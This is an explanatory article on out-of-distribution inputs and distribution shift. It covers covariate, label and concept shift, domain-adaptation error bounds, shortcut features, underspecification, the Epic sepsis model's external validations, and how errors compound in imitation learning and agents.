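# How deployed learned systems fail on unfamiliar inputs, and how to measure what the failures cost over time

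## What does it mean for an input to be out of distribution?

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Spam filters, chatbots and the vision software in cars are all learned systems. Developers train each one on one collection of data and then use it on other inputs, such as next month's email, streets in another country, or questions nobody asked during development. An input is out of distribution (OOD) if the population behind the training data would produce it rarely or never. Such inputs matter because the usual evidence that a learned system works is a good test score, which only covers the kinds of input in the test.

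### What a test score measures

Take a program that reads road signs. Its developers collect n examples, each a pair (x, y), where x is a photograph and y is the correct name of the sign. The program f contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, often millions of them. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores each answer; the simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps so as to lower the average loss over the examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk:

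R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The developers care less about these n photographs than about the population from which they came. That population of inputs and correct answers is the training distribution, P_train(x, y). The system's risk is its average loss over a whole distribution:

R_train(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from P_train

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate. Developers estimate it by holding examples back from training and scoring the trained system on them, since a system can do well on its training examples by memorising them. If the system gets 3% of 10,000 held-back examples wrong, the estimate is accurate to within about a third of a percentage point.

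That precision holds only for the distribution that supplied the test. The inputs and correct answers that the system meets in use come from the deployment distribution, P_deploy(x, y), which has its own risk. Suppose the sign reader is right on 98% of daylight photographs and 70% of night ones, and 95% of the test photographs show daylight. Its test accuracy is 96.6%. A delivery firm then fits it to vans that do half their driving at night, and its accuracy on the road is 84%. The error rate has risen from 3.4% to 16%, although the system's parameters haven't changed. A bigger test set with the same mix of photographs would only have produced a more precise estimate of the 96.6%.

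### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the two populations:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines data as OOD when its distribution differs from the training distribution. No two real collections of data match exactly, so by this definition almost every deployment is out of distribution. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the definition and separate four things that people mean by the term: a transformed version of the training distribution, a related distribution, the complement of the training distribution, and a synthetic distribution. They worry that "works on OOD data" can describe success on either blurred copies of familiar pictures or pictures of unfamiliar objects, even though a method that handles the first may not help with the second.

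It helps to ask which part of the distribution changed. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The joint probability of input x and answer y can be written as P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y), where P(y | x) is the probability of y given x, and P(x | y) is the probability of x given y. In each standard type of shift, one factor in one of these products is assumed to change while the other stays the same.

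In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. (A covariate is an input variable.) *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The night images look different, but the correct label for a stop sign is the same.

In **label shift**, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. During a flu epidemic, for example, many more patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes connect label shift with "anti-causal" prediction, in which the system infers a cause (the disease) from its effects (the symptoms).

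**Concept shift** changes P(y | x), so the same input has a different right answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of soft drinks, which have different names in different regions of the United States. It also mentions job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness.

The types of shift overlap more than their definitions suggest. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If 2% of all patients have flu, a feverish patient has it with probability 14%; if 20% do, the probability is 67%. So label shift also changes P(y | x), even though the definition of flu stays the same. In practice, the types differ in which factor the engineer can trust to stay the same, and Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that the factor assumed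 to be stable needs checking.

Sometimes the data can't show whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. If the training set contains no night photographs, P_train(y | x) is undefined for a night photograph and can't be compared with its deployment counterpart. We are confident that a stop sign means the same thing after dark because we know about road signs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift becomes ill-defined where training and deployment inputs don't overlap, and proposes a replacement that stays well defined.

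Another usage of the term confuses readers. Most work in image classification takes "out of distribution" to mean that the input belongs to a class absent from training, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). A program that can answer only "cat" or "dog" has no correct answer available for an aeroplane, whereas the sign reader at night always has one.

One source of shift that the formula does not show is a fault in the software around the model. Hodge and colleagues mention a module that calculates temperature in Celsius for a system that assumes Fahrenheit. They list it as a cause of covariate shift, but it also changes the right response to the same recorded number, because a reading of 30 used to mean frost and now means a hot afternoon. The weather has not changed, so the repair is to fix the module. Retraining on the faulty readings would make the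 system depend on the bug.

The other source is the system itself. A lender that uses a model to approve loans learns who repays only among the people it approved. A music service collects most of its clicks on songs it ranked at the top. As Zhao notes, deployment data can depend on the model's own behaviour. P_deploy then depends partly on f, so nobody can sample it fully before release. For a robot or an AI agent, this happens within a single task, because each action helps determine the next input.

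### Unusual inputs, changed populations and worse performance

Whether an input is unusual, whether the population has changed, and whether performance has fallen are separate questions that need different evidence. Judging whether an input is unusual requires only that input and a description of the training distribution. Detecting a change in the population requires many inputs. A fall in performance is a rise in risk, so detecting it requires correct answers or some substitute for them.

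An input can be unusual and still come from the same distribution as the training data. If one hospital patient in fifty thousand is 104 years old, such a patient will occasionally appear even though the population hasn't changed, and the system may handle the case well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out more generally that an outlier may simply come from a sparse region of the training distribution. Whether an input counts as unusual also depends on the boundary in use. Safety engineers use an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they design a vehicle and argue that it is safe. Hodge and colleagues explain that a Chinese traffic sign lies outside this domain for a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside it, but may have appeared in so few training images that the model never learned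 it.

A population of inputs can change without containing unusual inputs or causing harm. If the delivery vans switch to daytime routes only, the mix of photographs no longer matches the test set, but each photograph is still ordinary and accuracy rises to 98%, which is higher than the system's test score.

Performance can fall without any change in the population if the operator swaps in a smaller, cheaper model. If the system is unchanged, a lasting rise in risk means that the joint distribution P(x, y) has changed, because risk depends only on the system and that distribution. Under concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes, but the inputs can look exactly as they did before, in which case a monitor that compares only inputs will not detect the change.

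The size of a shift also doesn't tell us how much performance will fall. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained small open language models on prompts from one user group, region or period and evaluated them on prompts from another. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o, a stronger model, compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on prompts from the same source as the evaluation prompts. They measured the shift with MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two bodies of text from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.96 for random splits of the collection.

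| What differed between training and evaluation | Average MAUVE (lower means more shift) | Comparisons lost to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% |

The user groups differed least and the regions differed enormously, yet the losses were the same. The lower figure for periods is harder to interpret because the comparison model's training data ran from the earliest month up to the evaluation month, so it largely overlapped with the other model's. A similarity score also doesn't measure which cues a system relies on. A slight shift can cause a large loss if it removes a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

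*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that developers should judge a runtime monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions, because good results at spotting unusual inputs can give a false impression of safety. But operators rarely have the correct answers. They have logged outcomes, which are the events the deployment recorded, such as a click, a rating or a closed ticket. Users care about the experienced outcome, which is whether they got what they needed. The two can differ widely. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model annotate 100,000 WildChat conversations, and in 79% of the conversations it marked as failures, the user had given no overt sign of a problem.

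### Why the term is hard to apply to language models

The discussion so far has assumed that somebody knows the training distribution, P_train. This is true for a road-sign reader, but it is harder to assume for a large language model, which is trained first on an enormous body of text and then in further rounds on instructions and conversations. *LUNA* (2023), which presents a framework for analysing such models, describes their training data as mostly either inaccessible or too large to explore. It adds that measurements designed for one task at a time do not suit a model that performs many tasks.

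Even full access to the training data would not settle whether a prompt is out of distribution. Most long prompts are new word for word but familiar in their parts, so whether one counts as unusual depends on which resemblances matter to the model. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) gives this as one reason for setting the training distribution aside, since researchers with the data still do not know which features the model uses. Outputs are also hard to specify, because a request such as one for a wedding speech has no single correct output. A mathematical account of OOD data for natural language "remains elusive" (*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, 2024), so researchers rely on working definitions.

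The simplest criterion for whether an input is out of distribution is its date. Text that appeared after the model's training data ends cannot have been in that data, though it can still closely resemble text that was. *LUNA* also points out that a benchmark built this way soon goes out of date as newer models arrive.

A second approach is to train a model from scratch, so that researchers know exactly what was in its training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to transform short letter strings using two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other shifts the whole string round by one position. Researchers can then check whether an input is out of distribution, for example because training left out its combination of operations, its length or its prompt format. In one experiment, training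 included every two-step combination except shift followed by shift. The models got the whole chain of reasoning and the answer right every time on combinations from training, but only 0.01% of the time on the missing one. Further training with a very small amount of the missing data quickly closed much of the gap. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tests a milder change by training a small model only on children's stories without typos, then giving it stories in which a chosen share of the words have one typo each. Both studies can define "out of distribution" clearly, but their models and tasks are far simpler than those in deployment, so a collapse on letter strings is weak evidence about a frontier model trained on countless combinations of operations.

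To stay close to real use, Seegmiller and Preum count only the prompts from the last stage of training as training data and ignore the vast body of text before it. They treat a prompt as out of distribution if it comes from a later period, another user group or another region. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. The shifts looked much closer to the random baseline by this measure than by MAUVE, and they suspect that the earlier training is the reason. Zhao's list for language models is broader and includes dialects, unfamiliar tools, new formats and very long contexts.

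*Internal Causal Mechanisms* defines a distribution shift as a change in a prompt's wording, such as deliberate typos, that keeps the task the same but makes it significantly harder for the model to answer accurately. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but because the definition includes difficulty, a drop in accuracy on such prompts cannot count as separate evidence that models do badly out of distribution.

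*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, tries to measure familiarity directly by estimating how much the content of its images overlaps with the training data of open models. It concludes with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least nine in ten of those models. It extends the argument to closed models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect, but calling the images "out of distribution" for these models rests on the assumption that their developers gathered much the same material as the developers of open models.

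## Why does a learned system get worse when its inputs change?

Training lowers a system's average loss on the training distribution and doesn't involve any other distribution. How well the system does elsewhere depends on what it learned and on what changed. Learning theory gives an upper bound on how much worse it can do, and the terms of that bound are a good guide to what can go wrong.

### An upper limit on the error

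Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known version. They consider yes-or-no decisions, such as those of a spam filter that developers trained on one group's email and now want to give to a new user. Let H be the set of models that training could produce, for instance every possible setting of a network's parameters. For every model f in H:

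R_deploy(f) ≤ R_train(f) + ½ d(P_train, P_deploy) + λ

R_train(f) is the error rate that an ordinary test score estimates.

The distance d compares the populations of training and deployment inputs. For any two models in H, the frequency with which they disagree may differ between the two populations, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of models. A change in the inputs that affects no model's output therefore adds nothing to d. Measuring d doesn't require correct answers for the inputs. Engineers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the best classifier they can find does little better than guessing, d is small.

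The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates on the old and new distributions for f*, the model in H with the lowest combined error. If λ is large, no model in H does well on both distributions, and training on the old data alone can't be expected to find a good one for the new. Concept shift appears in this term. If every correct answer flipped while the inputs stayed the same, d would be 0 and λ would be 1, because each model would be wrong in deployment exactly where it had been right in training. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually takes at least some labelled data from the new distribution, which a developer lacks before release.

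The proof takes three steps. The model f can be wrong on a deployment input only if f* is wrong there or the two disagree, so R_deploy(f) is at most R_deploy(f*) plus their disagreement rate in deployment. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate in training by at most ½d. Two models can disagree on a yes-or-no question only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate in training is at most R_train(f) + R_train(f*). Combining these bounds and writing λ for the sum of f*'s two error rates gives the limit.

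Each step assumes the worst case, so a high limit doesn't mean that a large failure is likely. For modern networks, the limit is usually too loose to rule out any error rate. If d is estimated from samples, the limit must also include an allowance for sampling error, 4√((2v log 2m + log(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of inputs from each population and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The remaining term, v, is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible combination. When v and m are both one million, the allowance alone exceeds 20, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

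### Thin coverage

The simplest reason a learned system gets worse is that its training set had few examples like the inputs it now receives. Training reduces the average error over all the examples, so rare kinds of input have little influence on what the system learns. Suppose night photographs made up 5% of the sign reader's training and test sets. Raising its night accuracy from 70% to 98% would have cut the average error by only 1.4 percentage points. On the delivery vans, which do half their driving at night, the same improvement would cut it by 14 points.

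The average loss does not depend on what a system does where it has no examples. The system still produces an answer there, often a confident one, based on what it learned from nearby examples. For example, in letter-string experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to the familiar length. When models failed on the combination of operations missing from their training, their intermediate steps were still correct every time.

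Another of their tests had the opposite result. Models trained on one order of the two operations had to apply them in the other order. The models' written steps were always wrong, but their answers were always right because the two operations give the same result in either order. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would have recorded perfect generalisation.

### Shortcut features

A system can also fail on inputs that resemble many of its training examples if it relied on a cue that no longer works. For example, a program that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds could use the bird's shape or the background. Shape gives the right answer 80% of the time in both training and deployment. The background gives the right answer 95% of the time in the training photographs, because most waterbirds were photographed over water, but only 50% of the time in deployment.

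| Cue the model follows | Accuracy on the test set | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the bird (stable) | 80% | 80% |
| Background (shortcut) | 95% | 50% |

The model that relies on the background scores 15 points higher than the other model on the test but 30 points lower in use, so a developer who chooses by test score will pick the wrong model.

Combining the cues doesn't help. If they make mistakes independently, they disagree on 23% of the training photographs, and the background is right in 83% of those cases, so the most accurate policy in training is to follow the background whenever they disagree. In deployment they disagree on half the photographs, and the background is right in only 20% of those cases. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would only make the training procedure more likely to choose the background. Adding photographs taken in deployment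 conditions would help. Once they made up more than a third of the training set, the background would be right less than 80% of the time in training too, and following the shape would be more accurate.

The example also shows that the theoretical limit can be of little help in choosing between models. Suppose H contains only these two. Then λ is 40%, the sum of the shape model's 20% error in training and 20% error in deployment, and ½d is 27%, because the two models disagree on 23% of training inputs and 50% of deployment inputs. The limit for the background model is 5 + 27 + 40 = 72%, but its actual deployment error is 50%. The limit for the shape model is 20 + 27 + 40 = 87%, but its actual deployment error is 20%. Because d and λ are the same for every model in H, the limit always ranks models by their training error, which here is the wrong order.

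Researchers have found such shortcuts in many fields. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, background artefacts, rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb in medical data, and adds that a model can treat gender or race as a cue when it merely correlates with the answer in the training set. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that simple linear classifiers learned to use a misleading cue even on tasks easy enough that one would expect them to ignore it. They traced this to two kinds of skew, one geometric and one statistical, that the correlation between the cue and the answer produces in the data.

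Exceptions in the training set, such as a duck on a lawn, often don't improve what the model learns. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) attributes this to how the model fits them. It handles the many ordinary examples with one shared rule but fits each exception separately, in a way specific to that image. By the end of training, its loss is low on both, so the loss no longer distinguishes them. But the separate fits are fragile, and a fixed small disturbance to the input flips the model's answer on exceptions far more often than on ordinary examples.

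Kumar used that difference to find the exceptions and gave them more weight in training. On Waterbirds, a standard image dataset built much like the example above, accuracy on the worst group of birds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. With labels that identified the groups directly, it reached 85.8%. The training set already contained most of the information needed to avoid the shortcut, but ordinary training used it poorly.

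### Underspecification

In the bird example, the training data favoured the shortcut. If the background had instead been right 80% of the time in training, the two models would have tied on the test. Some accident of training, such as the random numbers that set the initial parameters, would then have determined which one the developer got. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term underspecification for cases where a training procedure can return many models that have equally good test scores but behave differently in use.

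Camelyon17 is a collection of breast-cancer tissue slides from several hospitals, used to test whether models can detect tumour in small patches. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on slides from some of the hospitals and tested them on slides from another, where staining and imaging differed. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation (training on artificially altered copies of the images) considerably reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

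*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes counting how many different models can be trained to the same standard, to measure how far the data are from determining a single solution. It proposes adding information about the task, because the test score cannot distinguish between these models. For example, a pathologist can specify that stain colour is irrelevant, which the labels do not show.

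### Does a good test score predict good performance elsewhere?

Camelyon17 was an exception to the more encouraging main finding of Miller and colleagues, that a model's score on familiar data usually predicts its score on shifted data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each one on both kinds of data. When they plotted one score against the other, on scales stretched so that gaps near 0% and 100% counted for more, the points fell close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 when the familiar data came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the shifted data came from a later reproduction of its test set. It was 0.984 for satellite images when the shifted set came from later years and the researchers scored each model on its worst region.

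This pattern became known as "accuracy on the line". Many researchers took it to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, since a model that got its test score from a shortcut should fall below the line. Most models still did worse on the shifted data, but the size of the drop followed a regular pattern. Drawing the line for a new setting also requires collecting labelled data there and scoring a range of models on it.

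*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) later found that the line can slope downward when the training set combines wrong labels with irrelevant features that a model can use to memorise them. On coloured images of handwritten digits, models with better test accuracy also had better accuracy under shift when few labels were wrong, but worse accuracy under shift when many were. The same reversal appeared on satellite images from Functional Map of the World, the source of the 0.984 above. Models whose training stopped before they had fitted the wrong labels kept the usual upward slope. Real training sets contain wrong labels, so the reversal isn't confined to artificial cases, although producing it took a lot of noise.

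A more serious objection is that average accuracy can hide which model is better for most patients. Suppose model A scores 90% at the hospital where it was developed and model B scores 85%. At a second hospital, A scores 70% and B scores 72% on the largest group of patients, who are 77% of the total. On the remaining patients, A scores 95% and B scores 80%. A still scores higher overall, 76% to 74%, even though most patients there would be better off with B.

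In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in standard collections. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per collection and searched the shifted test data for subsets on which models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. For chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data was 0.86 over all 71,433 images from the unfamiliar hospital system, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. The table gives the largest subset in each collection for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

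| Shifted test data | Examples | Largest subset with a reversed relationship | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, other identity groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs of objects, new collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
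| Wildlife cameras, new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects drawn as sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that, in the medical study, some of the models that performed best at the first hospital performed worst on up to 75% of patients at the second.

Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation with another, to guard against finding a negative correlation only because they had searched for one. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets made up of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so hard images alone don't explain the reversal. The small share for sketches also shows that the search doesn't always find much.

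It is less clear what the subsets have in common. In the wildlife collection, they include half-hidden animals and infrared pictures, unlike the centred daylight shots typical of training. In the X-ray subset, a label for a particular group of lung-lining conditions was only modestly more common than in the full set (68% of images compared with 61%), so a hospital would struggle to use it to identify the affected patients in advance. The result is still strong evidence that models may rely widely on shortcuts even when the average correlation is high.

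Shortcuts also break methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared these methods and found that they fail when subgroups come from a strong misleading correlation. The methods worked when a collection was split by category, which creates subgroups without such a correlation.

### Do scale and broad training solve the problem?

"Scale" covers several changes with different effects. For the image classifiers of Miller and colleagues, more data from the same source, a larger model and longer training all raised accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but the line relating the two accuracies stayed the same. Pretraining on a larger and more varied collection had mixed effects. It put models on a different line for the wildlife camera images but not for the satellite images, and it did not make performance on tumour slides from the new hospital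 any more predictable.

Training on data from a wider range of sources can help because it makes fewer inputs unfamiliar. It can also keep the system from relying on a shortcut, because a cue that works in one source may fail in another, as happened when photographs from deployment made up a third of the bird program's training set. But the system can still learn a shortcut that works in every source, and its training data will be out of date if the correct answer changes after collection ends.

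Zhao and colleagues make a strong case against relying on scale for language models. They hypothesise that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, works only as far as the question resembles the training data, whatever the model's size. Their models ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and failed in similar ways. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, two openly available models with broad pretraining, showed similar trends after further training on the letter tasks. They also derive an upper limit on test error that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. Like the limit of Ben-David and colleagues, it shows that error could be high, not that it will be, so their argument rests on the experiments.

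Those experiments can also be interpreted differently. Where training left out one of the four pairs of operations, a model could fit the data perfectly either by learning two operations and how to chain them, which is the general solution, or by learning three separate routines. The data don't favour either solution, so this is a case of underspecification. With thousands of operations and combinations, memorising each combination would take far more capacity than learning to compose them, so broad training could favour the general solution. This interpretation fits the quick repair, which took only about 1.5 examples of the missing combination per 10,000 and suggests that the models already had most of what they needed.

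Evidence from models with ordinary training is mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite Mirzadeh and others, who found that irrelevant phrases substantially lowered a model's performance, and Shojaee and others, who found that accuracy on puzzles collapsed beyond a certain complexity. Zhao and colleagues also cite studies in which written reasoning partly improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, and others in which models generalised reliably when the old and new problems shared an underlying structure.

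Frontier models at the end of 2026 write programs and mathematical proofs that did not exist when their training data was collected. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that written reasoning only replays stored examples. But a new proof may combine familiar steps, so its novelty alone doesn't place it far from the training distribution. Proof checkers and software tests also discard failed attempts, so we can't tell from the successes how often the model goes wrong when nobody checks. Larger models trained on broader data handle a much wider range of problems well, but how often a given model fails still depends on who uses it and can't be determined from its parameter count.

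### The Epic sepsis model

Many of these problems affected a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic built the model on pooled data from three health care organisations, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

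In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They measured its AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Out of 1,000 patients, about 70 had sepsis and about 180 triggered an alert, but only about 22 of those 180 had sepsis.

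A change of hospital explains only part of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but addressed a different question, because the company had trained its model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

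The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. An order for antibiotics predicts sepsis well because doctors write one when they suspect an infection, but an alert that comes after the order adds little to what they already know. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. It scored the model three times, each time removing more of the predictions that came too late to be useful.

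| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Early scores also rest on fewer measurements, so the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 doesn't isolate the effect of the clinicians' orders. Still, the fall fits the pattern of a shortcut feature. Unusually, the cue fails at the same hospital and for the same patients, because a prediction has to be made before the cue exists to be useful.

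Performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need it. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled results covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. Disagreement between sites was 99.7% on a scale that runs to 100%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUROC range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external evaluations. The 0.47 comes from Kamran and colleagues' strictest test, so it reflects a harder question as well as differences between hospitals.

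The patients changed over time too. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic. An increase in alerts is a good reason to check accuracy, though it doesn't prove that accuracy fell.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original formula with a more flexible type of model and let each hospital adjust the parameters using data from its own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of the disease. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

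Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions side by side on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This is good evidence that the new version depends much less on clinicians' orders.

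Hospitals still needed different alert thresholds with the improved model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. All four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so Wong and colleagues could not tell how it performs without that step. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still ran the old one.

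Even these figures cover only the sepsis that somebody noticed. Under the study's criteria, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated was recorded as not having sepsis, and if the model had also missed the case, the lack of an alert counted as correct.

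## How do small errors build up within one task?

A sepsis alert depends on a single prediction, but many learned systems make a long series of decisions, each affecting the next. Examples include a robot laying a table and an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools. The simplest estimate of how often such a system succeeds treats every step alike. If the system gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps right in a row with probability pⁿ.

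The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this probability has fallen to a chosen success rate s. Solving pⁿ = s for n gives:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step (p) | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% raises a single-step score by less than one percentage point but makes the horizon ten times longer. The success rate users need matters just as much. A system that can finish 693 steps half the time can finish only 10 steps 99% of the time.

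The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the system never recovers, so a single error fails the task. If one error makes others more likely, accuracy on the first step overstates accuracy on later steps. The formula underestimates the chance of success if the system can detect and repair its errors.

### Imitation learning

Research on imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions, explains most clearly how one error leads to another. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The recordings contain almost no views from the edge of the road, because the driver rarely went there. If the program makes a small mistake and the car drifts towards the edge, the next input is out of distribution, and the program is more likely to steer badly again.

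Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner's regret, meaning its total cost minus the expert's, can grow with the square of the task's length. Let the task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert visits, which an ordinary test on held-back recordings measures.

Imagine that the learner and the expert start in the same situation and meet the same chance events. They stay together until they first choose different actions. Write ε_t for the learner's error rate at step t in the expert's situations, so that ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T = Tε. The chance that the two first part at step t is at most ε_t. After that, the learner may be in situations that its training data never covered, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. At most T steps remain, so:

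regret ≤ Σ ε_t × T = εT²

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a learner that always stayed in the expert's situations would make 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 steps. The bound allows up to 10, and up to 40 for a task twice as long.

Errors do build up this badly in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which each output in a sequence depends on the one before. One error makes every later output wrong until a second error reverses it. For the same error rate and length, the formula for this example gives an average of 4.7 mistakes, 47 times the 0.1 expected from the test error.

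Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner carry out the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to the training data, retrain the learner, and repeat from step 2.

The learner now gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Let ε be its error rate in the situations it visits itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest, letting the learner control one more step raises the expected cost by at most u times its error rate at that step. Summing over all T steps gives a regret of at most uTε. DAgger comes within a constant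 of this limit after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, where ε is now the error rate of the best available policy on all the situations collected.

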